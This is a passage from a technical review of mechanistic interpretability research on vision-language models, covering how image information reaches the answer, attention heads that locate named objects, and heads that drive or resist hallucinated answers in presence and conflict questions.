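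Much of the apparent disagreement between this and the results from LLaVA may come from the questions the studies asked. Neo and colleagues asked open recognition questions and found signs of direct reading. Zhang and colleagues used six types of question, of which three offered two options and the others mostly involved locations or two objects.

The "direct" route may still pass through intermediate tokens, though. Salazar and colleagues never patch the markers that separate the question from the model's reply. These markers come after the image and can attend to it, so they could pass image information on to the answer position. The experiment shows that recognition does not depend on image information in the question's words, but it does not rule out a route through the markers.

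The restoration score can also miss a weaker contribution from the question tokens, because it uses probabilities. If the original answer leads the counterfactual one by 8 logits and patching the question tokens halves the lead to 4, the counterfactual answer still has a probability below 0.02, and the score is about 0.02. Such large leads are likely on drawings of single shapes, where the model is always right. Logit differences would show whether the question tokens contribute nothing or contribute but are outweighed.

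### When a knockout activates another route

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the question tokens could supply the answer if the model had to rely on them. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and inserted the question-token states from a run with the real image. The model recognised every drawn shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. With a plain black or white image instead of noise, it recognised 91.7% of the objects in photographs. The question tokens thus contain the object's identity even in the task where the image tokens normally determine the answer.

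The model can also use this copy when the direct pathway is blocked. Patching had shown that recognition uses the direct pathway when both are available, but hiding the image from the answer position in every layer did not reduce recognition accuracy. Salazar and colleagues call text mediation a fallback in this case. Their knockout therefore shows what the model can do without the direct pathway, rather than which pathway it normally uses.

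The small effects in the earlier studies are hard to interpret because the model can fall back on another route when one is blocked. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change when they hid the image from the answer position, but the model may have been using that direct pathway until they blocked it. Their knockouts also covered only nine layers at a time, so the answer position could still read the image in the other layers. In the table from Neo and colleagues, hiding the object and its neighbours in all layers did nearly twice as much damage as hiding them in the most damaging single range of layers.

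The fallback may be an unused route that switches on after a failure, or the question tokens might always contribute a little and determine the answer only when there is no stronger conflicting signal. In the second case, when the question tokens are patched with the real image present, the stronger signal from the image tokens determines the answer, whereas noise removes that signal. Both accounts fit the results as long as the restoration score can miss small contributions.

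LLaVA-1.5-7B responds differently to the same knockouts. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on recognising drawn shapes with the open prompt:

| Connection blocked in all layers | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to answer position | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Image to question tokens | 0 | 0 | −75.5 |
| Question tokens to answer position | 0 | 0 | −16.5 |

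All three models started at 100%. When Salazar and colleagues hid the image from the question tokens, LLaVA fell to 24.5%, the same score it gets without an image, even though the answer position could still attend to every image token. In this model, the direct pathway cannot replace the text-mediated one.

This is hard to reconcile with the patching results, in which LLaVA's recognition did not depend on the image information in the question tokens. One possible explanation is that these tokens normally take in the image from the first layers onwards, and the knockout makes their vectors so unusual that the answer position can no longer use them to determine what to look for. Patching avoids this problem because the inserted states come from a normal run with a different image. The score of 24.5% could reflect either lost information or a general breakdown, because Salazar and colleagues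 counted only the scores of the four valid shapes, and a model that always preferred the same shape would also be right about a quarter of the time.

### Which route a presence question is likely to take

Salazar and colleagues ask no yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, even in their additional experiments. One of their sources of photographs originally came with true-or-false statements about spatial relations, but they turned these into "where" questions. Any conclusion about how a model answers "Is there a dog in the image?" has to be inferred from their results on similar tasks.

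A prompt that lists the possible answers is the most obvious comparison for a presence question. Both name an object before the answer position, so the model can check the picture for that object at the position of its name. An open recognition prompt names no object, so at the answer position the model only has to identify what is pictured. But a list also contains the word that the model must produce. The model might mark "circle" as the correct option at the question tokens, then copy it at the answer position. A presence question names a dog but asks for "Yes" or "No", so copying a marked word would not be enough.

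Questions about an object's location may be a closer match. "Where is the dog in the image?" names the object without giving the answer, and about 90% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers followed the question tokens when the images were photographs. None of its answers did when the images were drawings, even though the question still named the shape, so naming an object is not enough for text mediation in that model. POPE uses photographs with several objects, which makes text mediation more likely than in a test with isolated shapes.

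In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that VLMs add information about an object's location to the vector of the word for that object, and then use the text tokens to reason about the location. According to Salazar and colleagues, the task used questions like "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", so the named objects were in the picture. In a presence question, the word "dog" could also acquire a location, which later tokens could treat as evidence for "Yes". An absent object would have no correct location to add. The left-or-right task does not show whether the model would then detect that something is missing or attach the location of a similar object.

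The masks on POPE are the most direct evidence, and they support text mediation in LLaVA-1.5-7B more than the general warning about fallbacks might suggest. A fallback can explain why masking the image from the output tokens had so little effect, but not why masking it from the question tokens reduced accuracy to chance. If the answer position could still attend to the image under the second mask, the direct pathway failed to compensate, as it did when LLaVA had to recognise shapes. The remaining alternatives are that the mask also covered the answer position, or that it disrupted the question tokens too much for the model to answer.

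Patching could rule out both. The model would be asked "Is there a dog in the image?" about a photograph with a dog and an edited copy without it, and only the question-token states would be swapped between the two runs, in all layers. If the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits followed the swapped states and not the image tokens, the answer would depend on the text-mediated pathway under normal conditions. The markers before the reply would need a separate swap, because an answer that followed the unpatched positions could otherwise reflect information read directly from the image tokens or passed through the markers.

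## Attention heads that look at the object asked about

Attention heads have to collect image information from the image tokens, whichever route that information takes. For the question "Is there a dog in the image?", a useful head would attend mainly to the patches that show a dog, and it would attend to different patches if the question were about a cat. Researchers have used several methods to find such heads, and these methods often select different ones.

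### How a head matches a name to a region

In a head that finds a named object, the query would encode the object's name and the keys would encode what each patch shows. The values can encode different features from the keys, so a head could attend to patches that show a particular animal and copy their colour.

As a made-up case, let 20 of LLaVA's 576 patches show a dog. When the question is about a dog, the head gives those patches a score of 6 before the softmax and all others 0. Ignoring the text tokens, the dog patches receive 20*e*⁶ / (20*e*⁶ + 556), or 94% of the attention. When the question is about a cat, nothing matches, every score is 0, and the same patches receive 20/576, or 3.5%. The weights still sum to one, so the head now copies an average of the whole picture. A head cannot simply return nothing when the object is absent. Later layers would have to distinguish this blurred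 average from the output of a real match. (Some heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which would be another way to signal that nothing matched.)

An early study, Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, found signs of this kind of matching in LLaVA. They asked about animals in COCO photographs, for example "What is the color of the dog?", and compared this with a text version in which the model read "Dog is brown" instead of seeing a picture. To find the important heads and patches, they measured how much a head's output *o* raises the log probability of the correct colour when added to the residual stream:

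$$S = \log p(\text{colour} \mid h_{\ell-1} + o) - \log p(\text{colour} \mid h_{\ell-1})$$

Both probabilities come from the logit lens. Replacing *o* with the part that the head copied from one patch gives a score for that patch. In 200 examples inspected by eye, the highest-scoring patches lay on the animal.

They then examined the 20 highest-scoring patches. The information the heads copied from these patches ranked the correct colour near the top of the vocabulary, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank) of 0.72, compared with 0.02 for a random colour. The residual stream at the same patches also contained the animal's name, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.32, compared with 0.0004 for another animal. When they changed the animal in the question, attention on these patches fell from 0.807 to 0.564.

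The fall in attention shows that the question affects where the heads attend, but the effect is modest. In the text version, naming a different animal in the question reduced the attention on the colour word from 0.768 to 0.279. With pictures, more than half of the attention stayed on the dog when the question was about something else. These heads seem to attend to a prominent animal whatever the question is, and to attend to it more when the question names it. The fall may also be partly due to how the patches were selected. A patch's score includes its attention weight, so the top 20 are patches that attracted a lot of attention under the original question, and almost any change to the question might reduce that attention.

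Many of these heads seem to have played this role before LLaVA was trained on images. Eight of the ten most important heads for the text version were the same in LLaVA and in the original Vicuna, and eight of LLaVA's top ten for text were also in its top ten for pictures. One head in layer 19 accounted for 19.4% of the total importance on pictures, up from 6.2% on text.

### Scoring heads by attention to the object

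Qian and colleagues devised a score for heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that uses absent objects as well as present ones. They read each head's attention at the first mention of an object, which in a presence question is the object word in the question:

$$S_{\mathrm{image}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{present}}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} A_{r,i}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{absent}}\Big[\sum_{i \in I} A_{r,i}\Big]$$

*A_r,i* is the attention from the object word *r* to image token *i*, *M* is the object's region and *I* is the whole image. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on the object when it is present and 0.5 on the image when the object is absent. A second head puts 0.3 on the object when it is present and 0.05 on the image when it is absent. The first head attends to objects more, but the second scores higher (0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, against 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1) because its attention to the image depends more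 on whether the object is there.

Qian and colleagues also calculated the score separately for objects named in the prompt and objects that the model named in its own captions. The two resulting rankings of heads were largely uncorrelated. Studies of attention during captioning may therefore describe different heads from those that matter for answering "Is there a dog in the image?"

A second score identifies heads that promote the correct answer. It is the increase in log probability that a head gives the correct answer minus the increase it gives the incorrect one. The ranking of heads on POPE's adversarial split correlated at 0.82 with the ranking on the random split, and at 0.84 with the ranking on an adversarial set built from a different collection of photographs. When Qian and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the correlation was only 0.12. Some of this difference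 is unsurprising, because a head that raises the probability of "Yes" need not raise that of the letter "B". These correlations do not cover the heads selected by attention to objects, which might still serve the same function in both formats.

To reduce errors, Qian and colleagues doubled the outputs of the 10 best heads by the image score and the 20 that most favoured correct answers. They also set the outputs of the 20 heads that most favoured incorrect answers to zero. They had selected all these heads on other photographs. The table gives results on the random, popular and adversarial splits of POPE. The counts of "Yes" answers are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1, and could be off by about ten:

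| Heads scaled | Accuracy | Correct "Yes" answers, of 1,500 | False "Yes" answers, of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 83.7 / 80.9 | about 1,145 | 95 / 135 / 220 |
| 10 image heads | 86.2 / 84.5 / 81.6 | about 1,185 | 105 / 150 / 235 |
| 40 answer heads | 86.4 / 85.2 / 82.5 | about 1,145 | 55 / 85 / 165 |
| Both groups | 87.2 / 86.0 / 82.8 | about 1,180 | 65 / 100 / 200 |

Strengthening the image heads helped the model recognise about 40 more of the objects that were present, but it did not reduce hallucination. False "Yes" answers seem to have risen slightly on every split. The reduction in false "Yes" answers came from the answer heads. These results fit the idea that the image heads carry evidence for an object, and that doubling them amplifies weak evidence whether or not it is correct.

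The gains are small, though, and Qian and colleagues do not report the effect of doubling ten random heads. The number of heads also matters. When they scaled only five image heads along with the answer heads, accuracy was 86.2, 85.8 and 82.7, nearly the same as when they scaled the answer heads alone.

### Visual retrieval heads

A stricter test is to remove the selected heads and check whether the model fails. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, did this for a task in which the model reads a description of an object and writes the coordinates of a box around it. They point out that most earlier scores for such heads have the same form:

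$$\Theta = \mathop{\Omega}_{s}\Bigg[\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t \in Q_s}\;\mathop{\Phi}_{j \in K_s}\, a(t,j)\Bigg]$$

For each example *s*, *K_s* is the set of image tokens inside the correct box and *Q_s* is the set of positions whose attention the researcher reads. Φ either sums the attention on the box or checks whether the most attended token lies inside it. Ω either averages over examples or counts how often a head ranks among the best.

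*Q*, Φ and Ω each have two options, which gives eight possible scores. Park, Choi and colleagues compared the options by masking the 20 highest-scoring heads and measuring the loss of accuracy. The choice of Φ and Ω made little difference, but for *Q*, accuracy fell much more when the heads were chosen by their attention from the coordinates as the model wrote them than from the description in the prompt. They call the resulting heads visual retrieval heads.

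Masking 20 of these heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The effect appeared in all eleven VLMs tested. Heads found in one model also mattered in another built on the same language model. When the heads found in Magma-8B were masked in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. The outputs were still valid boxes, but in the wrong place, so the masking did not simply break the model's ability to generate text.

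The same heads also matter for questions that don't ask for a box. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 51.0% on questions about attributes and from 78.2% to 36.9% on a spatial benchmark. Masking random heads instead left accuracy at 74.3% and 76.4%. One published example is a presence question, "Are any purple jets visible?" The intact model described a small purple airplane and answered "Yes", but with the heads masked it wrote that no purple jet was present and answered "No". This is a single case, and the model wrote out its reasoning first, but it shows that masking these heads can make a model answer that an object is absent when it is in the picture.

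### Head attribution

Masking 20 heads at once can severely impair a model even if masking any one of them has little effect. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten VLMs "What is the main object in the image?" and blocked one head at a time from reading the image by replacing the image keys and values with average ones. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit.

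Backup heads can produce this result, since blocking one of two heads has no effect if either can supply the answer alone. Kim and colleagues therefore blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

The vector *x* has one entry for each head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is blocked. π is the logit of the correct answer, scaled so that it is 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked. The coefficient θ of a head is its estimated contribution, hence the method's name, head attribution. In the two-head case, the answer stays correct in three of the four combinations. The fitted model gives each head a coefficient of 0.5, so both now count as contributors.

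The linear model fitted well, explaining at least 77% of the variance on average in every VLM. Kim and colleagues then restored heads one by one, starting with the largest coefficients, until the scaled logit exceeded 0.8. They also blocked the most important heads until it fell below 0.2. Blocking required considerably more heads than restoring, and the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads is thus enough to supply the answer, but many others can supply it too.

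This result and the collapse after masking 20 visual retrieval heads come from different tasks, so they may not conflict. A model can name the main object using evidence from almost any part of it, but to draw a box around the object, it needs the exact position, which fewer heads may carry. Asking whether a photograph contains a large dog is probably closer to the naming task, and asking about a fork at the edge of a table may be closer to the box task.

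The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much the heads attend to the image. For example, some heads in LLaVA's early layers attend to it strongly but contribute little. The coefficients were similar for related kinds of object, and ten wordings of the question gave nearly the same pattern, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91.

Salazar and colleagues did not patch the markers before the reply, so their experiments left open whether those markers take in image information. Head attribution helps answer this. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most important heads passed image information mainly to pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" and the colon after it, the last token before the answer. Allowing only those positions to receive it preserved 97.7% of the logit that these heads supplied. The markers therefore take in image information when the question names no object, but this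 result does not establish whether they also do so when the question names one, such as "dog".

### How the choice of score changes the heads

The studies above use different models, tasks and scores, so it is unclear how far they describe the same heads. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) varied three choices within one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They read attention from the last prompt token, the question tokens or the generated answer. The request was either ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck."). The pictures were strips of six comic panels or six COCO photographs. For each of the twelve combinations, they took the 100 heads, out of 1,152, with the most attention on the correct panel.

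| What changes between two settings | Heads shared, of 100 (median and range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Source of the pictures | 84 (78–91) |
| Type of request | 55 (35–79) |
| Positions whose attention is read | 49 (36–79) |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so the settings agree on many more heads than expected by chance. But about half of the heads on the list change depending on where the researcher reads the attention.

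The settings include those of two published methods, one for visual retrieval heads and one from Gandikota and Bau's work on gaze heads, which attend from the last prompt token to the comic panel the model is describing. According to Kadir and Sonntag, forcing these heads to attend to a different panel made the answer follow that panel 83.1% of the time. They identify two weaknesses in this result. In the released code, the language model that scored the answers always had to choose a panel, and the comparison used only one random set of heads.

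Kadir and Sonntag tested every set of heads in two ways. The first test checks whether the model needs the heads. They blocked the heads from attending to the image while the model answered "Which of the following is shown in this image?" with four options. Their necessity score compares the loss of probability for the correct option on a matching picture with the loss on an unrelated one:

$$\mathrm{NCS} = \big[P - P_{\mathrm{masked}}\big]_{\mathrm{matching}} - \big[P - P_{\mathrm{masked}}\big]_{\mathrm{unrelated}}$$

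The two sets found from question tokens with a referring request scored 0.116 and 0.126. For each, 250 random sets with the same number of heads in every layer averaged close to zero, and none scored as high. Sets found from the last token, including the two found with the gaze-head method, did no better than random ones. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall also did no better than random sets, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that such attention is a poor indicator of a head's importance.

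Blocking 100 heads lowered the average probability of the correct option only from 0.995 to about 0.88, so other heads made up for most of the loss. The effect was larger on a grid of four pictures, where Kadir and Sonntag hid only the picture with the answer from the selected heads. The same two sets of heads then scored 0.381 and 0.333, out of a possible 0.716, while no set from the last token scored above 0.007.

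They also blocked the best COCO set at particular positions. Blocking it only at the question and options gave a score of 0.140, at least as high as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last position gave 0.000. In this task, the heads therefore bring in image information at the question and options. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that listing the possible answers moves a related model towards the text-mediated pathway. It could also explain why the results appear to disagree with those of Park, Choi and colleagues, who found the most important heads by reading attention during the answer. A model writing coordinates may need image information as it writes, whereas a model choosing a letter can compute the result beforehand. For a presence question with a one-word answer, it seems better to look at the object word and the tokens after it than at the answer.

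The second test checks whether the heads can steer the answer. Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the attention scores of the selected heads for one picture in the grid and subtracted 10,000 for the others. They then compared the probability of the correct option *c* when the heads attended to the correct picture and when they attended to a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{CERS} = P(c \mid \text{heads} \to \text{correct picture}) - P(c \mid \text{heads} \to \text{wrong picture})$$

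No selected set did better than all 20 of its layer-matched random sets. One of the two sets that the model needed most scored 0.148, against a random average of 0.147. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing with only one random set, as both published methods do, can make almost any result look strong or weak. Changing an attention score by 10,000 sends nearly all of a head's attention to one picture, and 100 heads copying from the same picture may well shift the answer whatever they normally do. A small pilot with weaker steering suggested that several of the selected sets differ from random ones, so their failure to beat random sets may be specific to this steering strength.

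The necessity result is the more reliable one, and a similar pattern appeared in most of the other models they tested. But all the tests are multiple choice, and none of the scores used here covers yes-or-no questions about an absent object, where the heads have no correct region to attend to. The score from Qian and colleagues does cover that case, but they did not test whether the heads it selects are necessary.

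### Pointing to a region and writing what it contains

A head that attends only to the dog could copy the dog's identity, its location, or something that later layers ignore. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, distinguished between these possibilities in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They then patched activations from a source run into a target run with a different picture and question, chosen so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter if it were transferred.

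At the word that names the shape, the researchers found 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 that match the request to a panel, and called them binding heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the source run moved the target's answer to the panel indicated by the source in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. They also patched the parts of the attention calculation separately, and most of the heads that mattered for the queries and keys were binding heads.

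| Taken from the source run | Letter that the target run gives | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The one in the shape that the source question names | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | The one in the panel where the source picture has the target's shape | 83.1% |
| Both | The one in the panel that answers the source question | 95.0% |
| Image values of the binding heads | The target's original answer | 95.4% |

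In every row, the model reads the letter itself from the target's picture. The first two rows are direct evidence that the queries carry the request and the keys carry the layout of the picture, as Yu and Ananiadou had inferred from attention weights. The last row shows that the heads' values carry only the location of the panel, which is the same in both pictures. The heads therefore write a pointer to the region instead of copying the letter.

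Two other groups of heads use this pointer. Relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry it from the shape word to the final colon. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from reading the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. Gaze heads at the colon then follow the pointer and retrieve the letter. This explains how image information can enter at a word in the question even though the content of the answer comes directly from the image later.

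A presence question might need only the first part of this sequence, because a successful match means that the object is there. But in these single-answer questions the named shape is always in the strip, so the experiment does not test what the binding heads write when nothing matches, which is the output a model needs to answer "No".

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured pointing and writing separately in four models from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. Each prompt contained several pictures, and only one of them showed the named object. A pointer head is one whose attention at the object's name falls mostly on the correct picture. To find writer heads, they trained a small network for each head to identify the correct picture from the head's output alone:

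$$s^{\mathrm{pointer}}_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{picture}\ i} a_{pj}, \qquad s^{\mathrm{writer}}_i = f(o_p)\cdot g(e_i)$$

Here *p* is the position of the name, *o_p* is the head's output there, and *e_i* is the average of picture *i*'s image tokens. The learned functions *f* and *g* map *o_p* and *e_i* into a common space. A single head pointed to the right picture out of ten between 79% and 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP, which compares whole pictures with text.

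Between 35 and 47 of the 100 best pointer heads were also among the 100 best writer heads, four or five times as many as chance would give. Still, many heads attend to the right picture but pass on little that identifies it, and some pass on identifying information without attending strongly to the picture. A trained network may also detect information in a head's output that the model itself never uses.

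To find out which heads the model relies on, Park, Yu and colleagues zeroed out up to 30 of them while the model answered questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" Removing heads that were on both the pointing and writing lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that only point had a weaker and less regular effect, and removing heads that only write had almost the same effect as removing random heads.

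These are yes-or-no questions about presence, so the result is more relevant here than most of the others. However, the selected heads are the ones that find the picture with the sofa. When the model answers wrongly without them, it may have searched the wrong picture, or searched the right one and failed to detect the bottle. Selecting heads at the word "bottle", with a single picture in the prompt, would distinguish between these explanations.

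## Attention heads that push the answer towards or away from the image

Researchers can also select heads by their effect on the answer instead of by where they attend. Most studies that do this use pictures that conflict with the wording of the question or with general knowledge, so the model's answer shows which source it followed.

### Questions that assume an absent object

In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used questions from the MMMC benchmark that assume the picture contains an object that isn't there. Each question has an unbiased version about the same picture. For example, if the picture shows a cat on a sofa and the question assumes the animal is a dog, the hallucinated answer would be "dog" and the factual answer would be "cat".

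The conflict run uses the biased question and the clean run uses the unbiased one, so the two runs differ only in the text. Jiang and colleagues measure the model's preference for the hallucinated answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(\text{hallucinated} \mid x) - \log p(\text{factual} \mid x)$$

Both answers are single tokens, so this equals the logit difference, hallucinated minus factual. They then replace one head's output in the conflict run with its output from the clean run. The head's score is the resulting drop in preference, averaged over 256 examples:

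$$I = \mathcal{L}(\text{conflict}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{conflict with the head patched})$$

If the patch reduces the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 2 to 1.5, the head's score is 0.5. Heads with positive scores are classed as hallucination-driving, and those with negative scores as hallucination-resisting.

Jiang and colleagues call this path patching, but by the usual definitions it is activation patching, because their formula replaces the head's whole output and they describe no restriction on which later components receive the change. A driving head might therefore make "dog" more likely directly, or only influence a later head that does.

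In all five models, both kinds of head were concentrated in the middle and deep layers. The driving heads' scores added up to about 1.5 times those of the resisting heads, but were spread more evenly across heads. The five strongest heads of each kind accounted for 14% of the driving total and 27% of the resisting total. These totals are only a rough guide to the balance between the groups, because the effect of changing several heads at once may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

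As Jiang and colleagues point out, the labels describe a head's effect on the answer, not the information it carries. A head that only copies the word "dog" from the conflict question would count as driving even if it carried no information about the image, because the clean question doesn't contain the false assumption.

Some heads also push the model away from the correct answer on ordinary visual questions. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) used ablation and patching to find the ten most helpful and ten most harmful heads for several types of question. In LLaVA, the harmful heads were often in layers 29 to 31, close to the output.

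### Removing the driving and resisting heads

Jiang and colleagues tested the strongest driving heads during answer generation by setting their outputs to zero. They zeroed 30 heads in each of the two Qwen models, 47 in InternVL3, 50 in LLaVA-NeXT and 64 in LLaVA, or roughly 3% to 6% of each model's heads. The table shows how often the answer followed the false assumption before and after this change. They had selected the heads using only object conflicts, but the test also covered false attributes, false relations and a separate benchmark, SCI, in which the text names a substituted object.

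| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5% | 55.4 → 48.4% | 56.9 → 47.4% | 64.0 → 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9% | 55.7 → 44.3% | 58.8 → 55.5% | 44.6 → 39.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4% | 65.4 → 33.0% | 67.7 → 47.7% | 94.8 → 76.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9% | 84.9 → 59.1% | 80.3 → 62.3% | 94.0 → 75.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1% | 94.3 → 77.4% | 92.5 → 79.5% | 99.2 → 95.0% |

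The rate fell in every case but stayed high in most. Removing the same number of random heads hardly changed it, and removing the resisting heads raised it. When Jiang and colleagues removed the top 30 of each kind together, the rate often returned to about its original level or went above it. This is compatible with the driving heads having the larger total, because the top 30 heads account for a larger share of the total in a concentrated group than in a dispersed one.

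The driving heads also seem to be useful. Jiang and colleagues built a classifier that detects conflicts from the outputs of the resisting heads, and removed the driving heads only when it detected one. Accuracy on the unbiased questions still fell by 6.5 points in LLaVA and 4.7 in InternVL3, though by less than 2 in the other three models. Some of this loss may come from false positives. A classifier trained on the driving heads did about as well, so the results do not show that the resisting heads specialise in detecting conflicts.

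A presence question is different because it mentions a dog without claiming that there is one. The competing answers are "Yes" and "No" rather than two object names, so a head that raises "dog" over "cat" may not change Δ. Such a head could still matter if the model treats the mention of a dog as evidence that one is present, but these experiments don't test that.

### Heads that copy a false number from the prompt

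Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied prompts that overstate how many objects a picture contains. They first asked the model to count the objects and kept the pictures for which it answered correctly. They then asked it to describe the objects, but overstated the number by one to five, for example asking about four waterlilies when there were three. The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they accepted the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time.

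To find the responsible heads, Rudman and colleagues replaced each head's output at every position with its average over positions and counted how often this changed the model's answer from the prompted number to the true one. Replacing a single head in LLaVA-OneVision's first layer did so in 49% of cases. They then removed the most effective heads together, choosing how many separately for each model. In Qwen2-VL, removing three heads corrected 67% of the answers, but removing ten corrected only 3%, apparently because removing that many disrupted generation in general.

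| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Answers with the prompted number | 42.6 → 1.4% | 56.5 → 3.2% | 64.1 → 10.2% |
| The same, random heads removed | 42.6 → 37.8% | 56.5 → 54.6% | 64.1 → 58.3% |
| Answers with the true number | 45.7 → 77.8% | 37.7 → 70.7% | 30.5 → 70.9% |
| Accuracy on POPE | 89.3 → 89.3% | 85.0 → 86.0% | 86.3 → 87.3% |

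Removing the same heads also helped when the prompt named a false colour, so the heads are not specific to numbers. The share of answers that accepted the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

The POPE row is the most relevant result for presence questions. Heads that are almost decisive when the prompt makes a false claim have almost no effect when it only asks whether an object is there. All six POPE figures are consistent with a sample of 300 questions, in which one percentage point is three answers, so the small gains could be chance. Overall accuracy could also stay about the same if one kind of error, false "Yes" or false "No", fell while the other rose. Still, these heads are unlikely to play a large role in presence questions.

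Many of the heads that push the answer towards or away from the image are in very early layers. Of the ten highest-ranked heads in each model, LLaVA-OneVision has seven in its first layer, Qwen2-VL has five in its first layer, and Janus-Pro has three in its first two layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model and share five of their top ten heads, which suggests that the behaviour comes mainly from the language model.

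Jiang, Wu and colleagues found their driving heads much deeper in the model. One explanation is that early heads spread the false claim through the text and deeper heads use it to choose the answer. The interventions also differ. Patching from a clean run changes only what depends on the false assumption, whereas averaging a head's output over positions erases everything the head would have written at a particular position. Damage in the first layer affects all later layers. Rudman and colleagues acknowledge that removing these heads may change what other heads do, and they found that attention to the image increased afterwards.

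The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, while the top head in Janus-Pro attends mostly to the image. Removing either head often makes its model give the true number, so selecting heads by what they attend to would not have produced this list.

### Routing heads and writing heads

General knowledge can also compete with a picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked two questions about each. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", and the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red". The models often answered "blue" to both. For each model, the researchers kept only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212.

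They patched each head's output at the answer position from one question's run into the other's, in both directions, and measured the change in the logit difference (usual colour minus pictured colour). Most heads had almost no effect. The 2.5% to 4.8% that stood out were mainly in the second half of the network. Heads that moved the answer towards the source run's answer are called promoting heads.

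Setting the promoting heads to zero changed most of the "usually" answers to the pictured colour, but hardly affected the "here" answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models report what they see by default and need a few active heads to answer from knowledge instead. In a second experiment they kept the question fixed and changed the picture between its real and altered colours. The heads they found this way gave a different result:

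| Model | Promoting heads found by changing the question | "Usually" / "here" answers changed | Heads found by changing the picture: "usually" / "here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 / 1.4% | 1.4 / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 / 2.4% | 0.5 / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 / 7.5% | 3.8 / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 / 0.8% | 35.7 / 17.4% |
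| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 / 1.7% | 25.7 / 1.8% |

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads in the last column matter more for reporting the pictured colour than for recalling the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues still think the results support their conclusion, because no group of heads disrupted the "here" answers as much as the promoting heads disrupted the "usually" answers. But the first experiment found almost no effect on "here" answers partly because of how they selected the heads.

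The promoting heads are not specific to colour. Repeating the search on other odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, found 66 of the 74 heads again, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

Lietzow and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the heads they had identified. For each head, they subtracted its output under "usually" from its output under "here" and checked whether the pictured colour was among the 20 words that this difference favoured most. The colour was among those words in more than 80% of examples for a few heads in late layers, but almost never for most of the others, although patching had shown that those heads influence the answer. They call the late ones writing heads, because they add the answer word to the residual stream, and the earlier ones routing heads, because they change where later information comes from.

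In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the identified routing heads put about 20 percentage points more of their attention on the image under "here" than under "usually". In PaliGemma, the heads' attention to the image stayed about the same, so the difference there must come from what they copy.

### Why the logit lens finds only the writing heads

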